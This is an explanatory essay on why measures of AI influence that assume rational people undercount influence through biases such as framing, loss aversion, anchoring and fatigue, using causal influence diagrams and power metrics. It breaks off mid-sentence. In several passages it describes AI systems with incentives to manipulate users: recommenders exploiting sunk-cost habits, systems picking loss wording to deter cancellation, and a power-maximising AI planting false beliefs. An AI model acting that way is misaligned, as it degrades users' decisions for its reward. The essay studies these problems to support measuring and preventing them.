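# How measures of AI influence that assume rational people miss the exploitation of cognitive biases

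## What it means to measure influence on a person's choices

An influence measure assigns a number to how much a system changes a person's choices, beliefs or power to reach goals. Interest in these measures has grown as AI systems have come to mediate more of what people read, watch and buy. Anyone who builds a measure has to decide how to model the person being influenced. Many models of choice come from economics and assume a rational person who weighs evidence correctly and picks the best option. Real people depart from that model in predictable ways, which a system can exploit to change what they do.

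Suppose a streaming service sells access for $100 a year or $10 a month. One version of its payment screen describes the yearly price as a $20 discount, and another describes the monthly price as a $20 surcharge. Both screens show both prices and offer identical terms. The service randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each screen. The yearly plan attracts 300 customers on the discount screen and 420 on the surcharge screen.

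Measuring the change in behaviour gives an influence of 12 percentage points here, while a measure that counts only new information, new options or new incentives gives zero, because the wording supplied none of these. An analyst who sees only the surcharge screen might infer from customers' choices that 42% of them prefer to pay yearly. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. An analyst who expects people to make random mistakes might attribute the extra 120 customers to noise.

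### Influence as a counterfactual difference

The figure of 12 points is a counterfactual difference: what people do given the system's act, minus what they would have done under a stated baseline. Causal models write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x, as opposed to merely observing that value. In that notation the influence of the surcharge wording is

P(yearly | do(surcharge)) − P(yearly | do(discount)) = 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12.

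This is a net figure, so it could reflect 200 customers in a thousand who would switch to the yearly plan because of the surcharge wording and 80 who would switch away from it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) sets out the procedure an analyst needs to ask about one particular customer. The analyst takes what the customer did, infers the unobserved factors behind it, then holds those factors fixed and changes the screen. The answer always depends on a model of the customer, because nobody can observe the same customer seeing both screens for the first time.

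The measured influence also depends on the baseline. If 35% of people would have bought the yearly plan from a plain screen with two prices and neither word, the surcharge wording added 7 percentage points and the discount wording took away 5. The simplest baseline is the person's initial state, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find inadequate in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. People change without any manipulation, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. The alternative they describe is to estimate "natural shifts", meaning how the person would have changed without the recommender. Some settings have no neutral baseline. An organ-donor form must treat silence as either a yes or a no, and the default greatly affects how many people register.

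### Three ways to represent the person

The approach with the fewest assumptions treats the person as a variable that responds to causes. Carroll and colleagues model a recommender this way using a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the posts the system picks, the user's state and the system's reward, and arrows showing what affects what. If a path runs from the system's choices through the user's state to its reward, the system has an incentive to change the user, though it may not act on it. The diagram assumes nothing about how well the user reasons, so it is less likely to miss influence on a biased user. But an argument that works through evidence and a wording that works through a bias both appear as an arrow, and the graph alone does not show which is which.

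The rational-agent model says much more about the person. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe perfect rationality as maximising expected utility with every action, and add that in most environments this is not a realistic goal. Expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over the possible states s.

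A customer might think there is a 70% chance of watching all year and a 30% chance of quitting after six months. The expected cost of paying monthly is then 0.7 × $120 + 0.3 × $60 = $102, so the $100 yearly plan is the better choice if only money matters.

New evidence changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Suppose the customer barely watches anything in a trial week, as do 20% of people who later stay and 60% of those who later quit. The chance of staying falls from 70% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%. The expected cost of paying monthly drops to roughly $86, so the customer should now pay monthly. The trial week influenced the choice by giving the customer information. The words "discount" and "surcharge" appear in neither formula, and if the service chose the wording at random, they aren't evidence of anything, so this customer would make the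 same choice on either screen.

A common variant allows for mistakes. In the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model the person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)), summed over all options b.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a customer picks the better option. With β at 0.5 per dollar, the customer facing a $2 difference picks the cheaper plan 73% of the time, and one facing a $14 difference does so 99.9% of the time. At β = 0, every choice between two plans is a coin toss. The formula has some theoretical support. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that a person who finds it effortful to process information, and who allocates attention optimally, will choose by a rule of this general form. But the errors depend only on utilities, so with β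 fixed the model still predicts the same split of customers on both screens.

A behavioural model includes specific biases in its description of how a person chooses. *Loss Aversion and Risk Aversion in Non-Clinical Negative Symptoms and Hypomania* keeps the Boltzmann form but multiplies losses by a factor λ before computing utility. For a coin flip to win or lose $10, with β again at 0.5, λ = 1 gives an expected utility of 0, and the person accepts half the time. With λ = 2, the expected utility is 5 − 10 = −5, and acceptance falls to about 8%. On the two payment screens, λ = 2 makes a $20 discount count as +20 for the yearly plan and a $20 surcharge count as −40 against the monthly one, so the model predicts more yearly customers on the surcharge screen. The drawback is that the modeller must specify in advance both the bias and the reference point from which the person counts gains and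 losses.

### Four biases and how well they replicate

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic pattern of deviation from rationality, which distinguishes it from the random error in the Boltzmann model. Psychologists have catalogued some 200 biases. Anchoring, framing, loss aversion and fatigue matter most here because an interface or a chatbot can trigger them without changing the available options, but the evidence for them is uneven.

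**Anchoring** is the tendency of an estimate or valuation to move towards a number seen beforehand. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of babies born each day in the United States. Some first saw the figure 100 and others 50,000, and their estimates moved towards the figure they had seen. *Ok Google* recounts that Many Labs 1, a large joint replication project, found the effect again. The experiment in *Psychometrics Anonymous* also found it, with the anchor accounting for about a fifth of the variation in 165 people's estimates of births. People shown an anchor of 600 metres also gave lower estimates of the height of Mount Everest than people shown 13,800 metres. A rational person who takes the number as a hint will also adjust their estimate, so anchoring is clearly a bias only where the number carries no evidence.

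Framing effects arise when presenting a choice differently changes what people choose, even though the options, consequences and evidence stay the same. Amos Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment used a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Both groups chose between the same two programmes, each with an expected 200 survivors. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that about 75% chose the certain option under the first wording and about 75% chose the gamble under the second. No single utility function over outcomes is consistent with both majorities.

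The disease problem has replicated very well. Kühberger estimates the effect at about d = 0.60, meaning that the two groups differ by about 0.60 standard deviations, and likens it to raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. Many Labs 1 found 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a similar scale. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports 0.69. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) reports a pooled effect of 0.42 for a framing experiment in the later Many Labs 2 project, and finds no sign that unpublished failures inflated it.

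The evidence for other kinds of framing is weaker. Persuasive messages that stress gains differ in effect from those that stress losses by about d = 0.10, and one meta-analysis of food labels that Kühberger cites found a strong effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on intentions (0.05). Researchers also dispute what the disease problem shows. When James Druckman described the certain option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 dead, the framing effect disappeared. Perhaps people infer something from what the usual wording leaves out, in which case the frame carries information. Kühberger thinks framing effects reflect adaptive reasoning more than irrationality, though he grants that Druckman's result has more than one explanation.

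**Loss aversion** means giving losses λ times the weight of equal gains, with λ above 1. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted their model of risky choice to people's decisions between gambles and found a median λ of 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a broadly similar mean of 1.955. At that value, a person needs a possible win of about $20 to accept an even chance of losing $10.

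Researchers disagree about this average. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites two competing analyses. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated λ at 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data, keeping only the lotteries that had equal-sized gains and losses and were in no particular order, and got 1.07, which is hardly loss aversion. Measurement is part of the problem. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* argues that λ is hard to separate from a general tendency to say no in tasks where people accept or reject gambles. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* reproduced several classic patterns of risky choice in two experiments with other choice problems, but not loss aversion.

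Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Sixty per cent accepted the bet, which loses a dollar on average, compared with 28% of university students. A general taste for gambling does not explain the national result, since only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Across three surveys, about half of the adults were loss tolerant, meaning they weighed losses less than equal gains (λ below 1). A behavioural model that gives everyone a λ of 2 would therefore wrongly treat about half the population as loss averse.

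**Fatigue** is a decline in the care people give to their choices after many prompts, decisions or hours. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, where judges were much more likely to release prisoners they saw in the morning or just after a meal. Critics replied that the study probably overestimated the effect. Many later papers report similar effects. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts became less accurate after issuing many in a day.

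Andersson and colleagues tested the idea more rigorously. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then examined calls to a Swedish medical helpline, where callers reach nurses in near-random order. In the early afternoon, some nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and others for barely half an hour, and both groups took calls from the same queue. The tired nurses were not meaningfully more likely to fall back on their usual rating or to rate cases as more urgent. In all four main tests, which used subsets of several thousand calls, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. The share of calls rated most urgent did rise through the day, from about 15% in the morning to 21% around midnight, but the mix of callers probably changes too, and the researchers suspect that patterns of this kind explain some earlier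 findings. Trained nurses with decision-support software are in a very different situation from someone dismissing a tenth pop-up, so the result does not rule out fatigue effects everywhere, but it does mean that they should not be assumed.

### The claim and what would count against it

Influence is broader than manipulation. A weather forecast that leads someone to pack an umbrella influences that person without manipulating them. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) classify outputs as manipulative if they exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, but they concede that this distinction is hard to apply in practice. Others use hidden influence as the criterion, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts only in part. Carroll and colleagues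 consider incentives, intent and harm as well as whether the influence is hidden, and find no consensus definition.

The claim to test is that measures built on the rational-agent model, with or without random error, systematically undercount influence that works through cognitive biases. A measure undercounts if it gives a number smaller than the change in behaviour the system caused, as a zero would be for the two payment screens. A few examples cannot show that this happens systematically. The claim would be weaker if these measures captured the change anyway because they count what people end up doing, whatever the cause. It would be false for any bias that makes people harder to influence than a rational model predicts, because the measures would then overcount. Some apparent biases may also turn out to be sensible responses to information in the wording. Finally, a bias that barely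 changes real decisions leaves very little influence to miss, and the helpline evidence makes this a serious possibility for fatigue.

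## What measures built on a rational person count, and what they leave out

A customer pays $10 a month for a subscription that gives $8 of benefit, so keeping it leaves the customer $2 a month worse off than cancelling. When the customer asks to cancel, the company randomly shows one of two screens. One only asks for confirmation, and the other adds "you will lose your benefits". Both screens have the same two working buttons, and the customer already knows what cancelling means.

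A rational person cancels on both screens, since cancelling gives 0 and keeping gives −2 whatever the wording. The predicted influence of the loss wording is therefore

P(keep | do(loss wording)) − P(keep | do(neutral wording)) = 0 − 0 = 0.

Suppose that 27% of real customers in this position keep the service after the neutral screen and 40% keep it after the loss wording. The loss wording has raised the share who stay by 13 percentage points, but a measure that relies on the rational prediction records an effect of zero. That zero follows from a general result about which observations are useful to someone who decides optimally, so it doesn't depend on the prices in the example.

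### Why the wording drops out

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove this result for causal influence diagrams, the graphs of decisions, chance variables and utilities that Carroll and colleagues use for recommenders. They are mainly interested in AI systems, but their theorems cover any decision-maker who maximises expected utility, including the rational customer. The customer's diagram has four arrows:

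- wording → choice
- benefit → choice
- benefit → payoff
- choice → payoff

The first two arrows are information links, which show what the customer knows when choosing. No arrow runs from the wording to the payoff because the wording doesn't change the price or the service.

An observation is material if losing access to it would lower the best expected utility the decision-maker can reach. The customer has four possible policies. If the company shows each screen half the time, cancelling on both screens gives $0, keeping the service after only one gives −$1 on average, and keeping it after both gives −$2. A customer who couldn't read the wording could still cancel every time and get $0, so the wording is immaterial.

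The graph gives the same answer without any prices. An observation X is "nonrequisite" for a decision D if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}.

Here U_D is the set of utilities that D affects, and Pa_D is everything the decision-maker observes. The symbol ⊥ means that every path between X and those utilities is blocked, given the decision and the other observations. A known variable blocks a path that passes straight through it or branches out from it. But a variable where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path only if it and everything downstream of it are unknown.

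Two paths connect the wording to the payoff. One runs through the choice, which blocks it. The other runs from the wording to the choice, then to the benefit and on to the payoff. Knowing the choice opens this second path because the arrows from the wording and the benefit meet there, but the customer also knows the benefit, which blocks the path. The wording is therefore nonrequisite, and an analyst can delete its arrow to the choice. Deleting every such arrow gives what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction of the graph. An optimal decision-maker can have a reason to respond to a variable only if a directed path leads from that variable to the decision in the reduced graph, and none leads from the wording.

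The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy ignores the wording, but not that every optimal policy does. If the benefit were exactly $10, a rational customer would be indifferent and could follow the wording without losing anything. If the benefit differed from $10 by even one cent, the customer would no longer be indifferent and the prediction would return to zero.

Measures built this way do count other kinds of influence. Suppose the customer isn't sure how much they use the service and thinks the benefit is equally likely to be $4 or $12. The average is still $8, so without more information they cancel. A screen that accurately reports their viewing hours would show them which benefit is correct. They would keep the service in the $12 case and gain $2, so the report is worth $1 on average and raises the chance of keeping the service from 0 to 50%. Cutting the price to $7 would also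 persuade a rational customer to stay. But if the customer already knows their viewing hours, the report is removed from the graph, just as the loss wording is, so this model counts no influence from a reminder even if many people act on it.

The derivation depends on the assumed decision rule as well as on the arrows. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, make that rule explicit by attaching a "rationality relation" to each decision, which lists the policies the decision-maker might adopt in given circumstances. The usual choice is a best response, a policy that maximises expected utility given what everyone else does. They point out that the relation can also describe people who settle for any policy within some margin of the best. With a margin of $1, a customer might keep the service only after the loss wording, which costs $1 on average. Keeping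 it only after the neutral wording costs the same, so the relaxed rule allows the wording to matter but doesn't predict in which direction.

*Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the causal effect of fixing an AI system's policy as the resulting change in the probability of an outcome, assuming that the people and machines involved best respond to one another. In the paper's example, if a household robot cooks, the person does best to hire outside help with the rubbish, and if the robot offers to help with the rubbish, the person does best to join in. Both arrangements are stable. If they were equally likely initially, programming the robot always to help would raise the chance of collaboration from 50% to 100%, an effect of 0.5. Liu and colleagues designed the measure to steer AI systems towards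 outcomes people want, and it works for influence that changes a person's best response. But the best response to both cancellation screens is to cancel, so the formula gives the loss wording an effect of zero.

### The incentive to act through a person

The analysis changes if the company's system is the decision-maker and the customer is one of the things it can affect. The diagram is now screen → customer's choice → revenue. Everitt and colleagues' concept for this situation is the instrumental control incentive, which exists when a system can gain or lose utility through its effect on a particular variable. Formally, a system has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

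E[U_{X_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context].

The left side is the expected utility if X responded as though the system had chosen d and everything else stayed the same. In the example, the system does best by showing the loss wording, which brings in 0.40 × $10 = $4.00 per customer. If customers instead chose as they do after the neutral screen, the system would bring in $2.70 per customer. These figures differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the customer's choice. A graph allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

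This calculation uses only how often customers stay, so it detects influence that works through a bias as readily as influence that works through evidence. But the analyst has to take the 27% and 40% from data. If the analyst instead uses the rational-agent model to predict the customer's behaviour, revenue is zero after either screen and the incentive disappears, even though the graph is the same.

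Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) developed an earlier version of the concept in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to correct a definition that was too broad. Under that older definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it had no way to do so. Similarly, the subscription company would earn more if its service were worth $12 to the customer, but it can't change that worth through its wording. Their definition therefore excludes the service's worth to the customer but still includes the customer's choice.

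The definition gives only a yes or no answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. An analyst could subtract the two revenue figures and report $1.30, but that would measure the company's gain. If the company earned only $1 from each customer who stayed, the same 13-point shift would be worth 13 cents. The definition also leaves out side effects. A system rewarded only for fast page loads might pick the loss wording because that page loads faster. It would keep just as many people subscribed without having any incentive to do so.

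A recommender that can earn more clicks by changing users' opinions has the same kind of incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The company could similarly reward its system for the number of customers predicted to stay after seeing the neutral screen, which would remove the incentive to prefer the loss wording. A model trained on customers who had seen the loss wording would not work, because its predictions would include the influence they are meant to exclude. Carey and colleagues add that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable is a proxy for it.

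### From incentives to manipulation

In judging manipulation, Carroll and colleagues consider intent, covertness and harm as well as incentives. They use the instrumental control incentive to make the idea of an incentive precise, but regard it as neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with too little data or training may never learn to change people, even if doing so would increase its reward. Conversely, a system with random initial settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a language model could pick up manipulative phrasing from its training text without being rewarded for using it.

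One of their examples shows how a bias can create an incentive. A recommender rewarded for engagement might steer viewers into a long video series, because people who have already put hours into something tend to carry on. Those hours don't change how enjoyable the remaining episodes will be, so a rational viewer who knows how good the episodes are would ignore the time already spent, just as the rational customer ignores the loss wording. A model that assumes rational viewers would predict that the tactic has no effect.

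Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One test they discuss is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If customers stopped responding to the loss wording and the system switched to another phrase that kept them subscribed, that would be evidence of intent. Covertness is harder to judge on the cancellation screen. The customer can read every word but may not know that the company uses those words because they reduce cancellations. Asking customers whether they noticed any influence can itself prompt them to say yes.

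Measuring harm can reintroduce the assumption that people choose rationally. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Each customer who stays because of the loss wording is $2 a month worse off, so the wording harms them. An analyst can identify this harm only by knowing the $8 benefit independently of the customer's choice. An analyst who relied on revealed preference would conclude that anyone who stayed must value the service at $10 or more, and would find no harm.

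Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but Carroll and colleagues think this goes too far. A tutoring system that orders maths exercises to improve learning has to change what students believe, and students can consent to that.

### Measures of human power

Another family of measures asks how much a person can do, and treats a loss of power as the sign of harmful influence. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel that carries a person's actions through to later states, and measures the channel's capacity:

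E = max over π of I(a; s′).

I(a; s′) is the mutual information between the action a and the resulting state s′, or how many bits of uncertainty about the result are removed by knowing the action. The maximum is over every possible way π of choosing actions. On either cancellation screen, the customer has two buttons that reliably lead to two different results, so empowerment is 1 bit. The formula assumes the best possible use of the buttons rather than people's actual choices, so wording that changes only which button people press doesn't change empowerment. Empowerment is also hard to compute, so some researchers substitute the spread of end states that random actions would produce, which also ignores people's actual choices.

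Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does model how people choose. They want AI systems to aim at increasing human power without guessing what any individual wants. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, and then compute

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

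A person who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The measure raises each goal's probability of success to an exponent ζ, which is above 1 so that reliable outcomes count for more than gambles. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 in their experiment. A customer who might want to keep or cancel, and can do either for certain, has W = log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power.

The person's choices enter through V. Heitzig and Potham assume that the person acts on a habit, π⁰, with probability ν and otherwise follows a Boltzmann rule with rationality parameter β. All three can depend on the situation and the goal, so framing can affect W if the two screens count as different situations. The table compares a broken cancel button with wording that makes half of the customers who want to cancel keep the service out of habit. It assumes that each customer gets one click and makes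 no mistakes apart from the habit.

| Cancellation screen | Would-be cancellers who succeed | Empowerment (bits) | W (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, both buttons work | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Cancel button fails half the time | 50% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loss wording, with the habit in the model (ν = 0.5, π⁰ = keep) | 50% | 1 | 0.32 |
| Loss wording, with the habit left out of the model (ν = 0) | 50% | 1 | 1 |

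The broken button and the loss wording prevent the same number of cancellations, but empowerment registers only the broken button. W registers both, but only if someone has already found that the wording triggers the habit and set ν and π⁰ to match.

Changing β is a cruder way to represent a frame. If the loss wording lowers β from 2 to 1, customers' chance of pressing the button that suits their goal falls from 88% to 73%, and W falls from 0.63 bits to 0.10. That would describe a confusing screen, which hinders people who want to stay as much as people who want to leave. An analyst could lower β only for customers who want to cancel, but with two buttons, any β of zero or more leaves their success rate at 50% or higher, so β alone can't represent wording that makes most would-be cancellers stay. The wording doesn't change the other ingredients of W, which are the set of possible goals, the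 effects of the buttons and the exponent ζ.

When a frame does affect W, it can move W in the wrong direction. Suppose customers act on habit 40% of the time. On the neutral screen, their habit is to press either button at random, so 80% get what they want whichever goal they have, and W is 0.36 bits. The loss wording changes the habit to keeping the service. Everyone who wants to stay now succeeds, but only 60% of those who want to cancel do, down from 80%. Measured power still rises, to 0.44 bits, because W squares the probabilities of success, which makes the gain for customers who want to stay count for more than the equal loss for those who want to cancel.

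W still captures things that empowerment misses. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a system maximising W would offer roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is about six when both β and ζ are 2. With 30 options instead of six, W falls from 1.09 bits to 0.31 because people make too many mistakes, whereas empowerment rises from 2.6 bits to 4.9. Labels also affect W. If a person has to guess which of a machine's two unlabelled buttons does what, each goal succeeds half the time and W is −1 bit. For a rational person, labelling the buttons raises W to 1 bit. The wording matters here because it informs the person about what each button does.

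Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple one-step setting, empowerment never exceeds W if the person is fully rational and ζ is 1. This guarantee fails as β falls, and they conclude that empowerment corresponds to fully rational people, while W is sensitive to the limits of rationality. But they chose their model of the person mainly to give AI systems good incentives, and they tested it only in a small grid world, where a simulated robot learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for a simulated human. They warn that a system might settle on convenient but inaccurate values for ν, π⁰ and β. They also acknowledge that a system maximising human power might give people false beliefs about one another where this helps them reach their goals. This would raise W, although many people would call it manipulative.

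### When the wording carries information

Every zero derived so far depends on the assumption that the customer learns nothing relevant from the wording. Defenders of the rational model can challenge that assumption. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between them. A framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the frames are also "information equivalent", meaning that listeners can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice.

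The usual example is ground beef, which people rate more highly when the label reads "75% lean" rather than "25% fat". Leong (2017) describes two explanations that treat this as a bias. The word "lean" may have pleasant associations, or it may make people recall favourable facts first, and therefore recall more of them. Neither has anything to do with the meat's quality. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the rival account, in which shoppers infer from "75% lean" that beef is usually less lean than this, and from "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, calls this "reference point information". A shopper who doesn't know how lean beef normally is would be sensible to use it.

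In the influence diagram, leakage adds an arrow from the benefit to the wording. Suppose again that a customer thinks the benefit is equally likely to be $4 or $12, but the company shows the loss wording to 80% of high-benefit customers and 20% of low-benefit ones. By Bayes' rule, a customer who sees it should put the chance of a high benefit at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%. The expected benefit rises to $10.40, so a rational person keeps the service. The wording is now material, and the rational model counts its influence correctly. Research on Bayesian persuasion studies how far a sender can move a rational audience in this way.

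By the same calculation, the customer should stay only if the chance of a high benefit reaches 75%. For leakage to explain why the customer stays, high-benefit customers must be at least three times as likely as low-benefit customers to see the loss wording. If the company shows that wording to everyone, its choice reveals nothing about the customer's benefit. If it targets people it expects to leave, and these are mostly low-benefit customers, the wording is evidence for cancelling, so leakage would predict that customers cancel.

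A rational model can explain some of the influence of defaults. An employee who doesn't know how much to save for retirement might reasonably read the default rate as a recommendation, especially from an employer with no stake in the answer. Carroll and colleagues instead attribute the effect of defaults on organ-donor registration to inertia and the mental effort of changing the default. A rational model can also treat effort as a reason to keep the default, but it has more trouble explaining a default's influence when changing it takes one click and the person has already decided what they want.

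Leakage can't explain the original subscription example, because the customer already knows that the benefit is $8. The wording therefore again has no effect on a rational customer's choice, even with the extra arrow in the diagram. Leakage can't explain other biases either. A number gives no information about the height of Everest to someone who has watched a researcher draw it at random. People who give in to the tenth identical prompt after refusing nine may do so out of fatigue, since the tenth adds no information. Loss aversion concerns how much weight people give to outcomes they already understand.

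Random assignment in an experiment doesn't show whether leakage explains the effect. It ensures that the wording carries no information about the individual customer, but customers don't usually know that the company picked their screen at random. They may falsely assume that the company chose its words for a reason, and draw a sensible inference from that. A better test would tell some customers about the randomisation and check that they believe it. Leakage would be a good explanation if the effect of the loss wording disappeared in that group, but not if all 13 points remained.

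*Framing Effects*, a reference entry on the subject, reports that researchers commonly take such effects as evidence that people's decisions are incoherent and that economists' rational models don't describe them. Leakage weakens that conclusion about people, but it does less to defend the measures. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from the benefit to the wording will still report zero, even if the customers who stayed reasoned perfectly well from what the wording implied. That undercount comes from a mistaken diagram, and adding the arrow corrects it. But if the customers already knew everything the wording could tell them, no extra arrow will make the rational model predict the change.

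## Why adding random error to the rational model does not recover the missing influence

A purely rational customer never pays $10 a month for $8 of benefit, so the rational model is wrong even about the neutral cancellation screen, where some real customers keep the service. The noisily rational model allows for their mistakes. With the rationality parameter β at 0.2 per dollar, the chance of keeping a service that leaves the customer $2 worse off is

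P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.2 × 2)) ≈ 0.40.

This formula does not include the wording, so the model predicts that 40% of customers stay after either screen, and the predicted influence is still zero.

Suppose that the words "you will lose your benefits" make customers see the $8 as a loss and give it double weight (λ = 2), while the price still counts once. Keeping the service now looks 2 × $8 − $10 = $6 better than cancelling, so

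P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 6)) ≈ 0.77.

The wording has raised the share who stay by about 37 percentage points, and the noisily rational model misses all of it.

The lower estimates of λ would give much smaller effects of 12 points at 1.31 and 3 points at 1.07. The model records zero in every case, so if the lowest estimate is right, it understates the effect by only 3 points.

### Bias recorded as preference or as carelessness

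Analysts usually don't know what a service is worth to each customer, so they work backwards from choices. Solving the Boltzmann formula for the value of keeping the service gives

u = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β.

An analyst who sees only the loss screen and correctly believes that β is 0.2 would estimate the customer's gain from staying as ln(0.77 / 0.23) / 0.2, or about +$6, when the true value is −$2. The analyst would conclude that the service gives $16 of benefit. Nothing in the data from this screen would reveal the mistake, because a customer who gains $6 would also stay 77% of the time. The fitted model also predicts 77% for the neutral screen, so the analyst would again find that the wording has no influence.

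Combining data from both screens doesn't solve the problem. If half the customers see each one, about 58% stay overall, and the formula gives a value of roughly +$1.70. That figure describes nobody's preference and predicts the wrong share for both screens.

An analyst can also mistake the effect of a bias for a change in β. Suppose the analyst knows that the benefit is $8 and estimates β from behaviour. In the earlier version of the example, 27% of customers stayed after the neutral screen and 40% after the loss wording. The analyst would estimate a β of 0.5 for the first screen and 0.2 for the second, and conclude that the loss wording makes people careless. The table shows both kinds of error for both versions of the example.

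| Share who stay, neutral → loss wording | Inferred value of keeping, if the analyst fixes β | Inferred β, if the analyst fixes the value at −$2 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% → 40% | −$2 → −$0.81 (β = 0.5) | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| 40% → 77% | −$2 → +$6 (β = 0.2) | 0.2 → no β of zero or more fits |

An analyst who lets β differ between screens records the 13-point change in the first row but wrongly attributes it to carelessness. This mistake can lead to wrong predictions about how the wording affects other people. Among customers who get $12 of benefit and should stay, the share who stay would fall from 73% to 60% if the wording made people careless. If the wording made people give the benefit about 15% more weight, which would also explain the 13-point change in the first row, the share would rise to 87%.

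### The 50% test

In the second row of the table, random error can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that keeping the service is worse than cancelling by d dollars. Then

P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(βd)).

When d is positive and β is at least zero, exp(βd) is at least 1, so P(keep) is at most 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only when β is zero. Giving every customer a different β doesn't raise this limit, because an average of numbers that are all at most 1/2 is also at most 1/2. The result also doesn't depend on the exact Boltzmann formula. If the errors in valuing the two options are independent draws from the same distribution, they are as likely to favour one option as the other, so customers choose the worse option at most half the time.

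A 77% share for the worse option is therefore evidence of something other than noise, if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. To match that share, the model would need a β of about −0.6, which describes people who tend to choose whatever is worse for them.

A choice can pass the test and still be biased. In this example, keeping looks as good as cancelling only if the loss wording makes people weigh the benefit at least 1.25 times as much as normal. A weight of 1.2 raises the share who stay from 40% to 48%, and an analyst who relied on the test would not notice the bias. The change from 27% to 40% also passes.

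The test requires that the same option is best for everyone, and this condition fails when tastes differ. Suppose that two thirds of customers get $12 of benefit and a third never use the service, so that the average benefit is still $8. With β at 0.2, 44% stay. With β at 1, 59% do, because most of the $12 customers now keep a service that is worth the money to them. A screen that only made people more careful could therefore raise the share who stay above 50%, even though the average customer loses $2 a month by staying. An analyst who assumed that everyone gets $8 would wrongly attribute the increase to a bias.

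Collecting more choices between the same two buttons may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that choices between pairs can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied population, and that people must rank three or more options to reveal it. A cancellation screen offers only two. Random assignment shows that the wording caused the difference between screens, since the mix of tastes is the same on both, but it doesn't show whether the wording worked through a bias or through careful thought. An analyst who knows how much each customer uses the service can learn more by applying the test separately to customers who benefit similarly from it.

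### Fatigue and a β that depends on the situation

A noise parameter suits fatigue better than the other biases, because a tired person may choose less carefully. If β halves with every five prompts, ten prompts lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 and raise the chance of keeping the service from 40% to 47.5%. An analyst who lets β depend on the number of prompts would record about 7.5 percentage points of influence, while one who holds it constant would record none.

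A falling β captures only part of what fatigue might do. However tired customers become, it can't make more than half of them stay. If exhausted customers click whichever button is largest, and the company has made that the "keep" button, far more than half could stay. The model would then need a default or a habit as well as noise. The assumption that β falls at all also needs evidence, which the study of Swedish helpline nurses didn't provide.

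Anchoring and framing require a shift in valuation:

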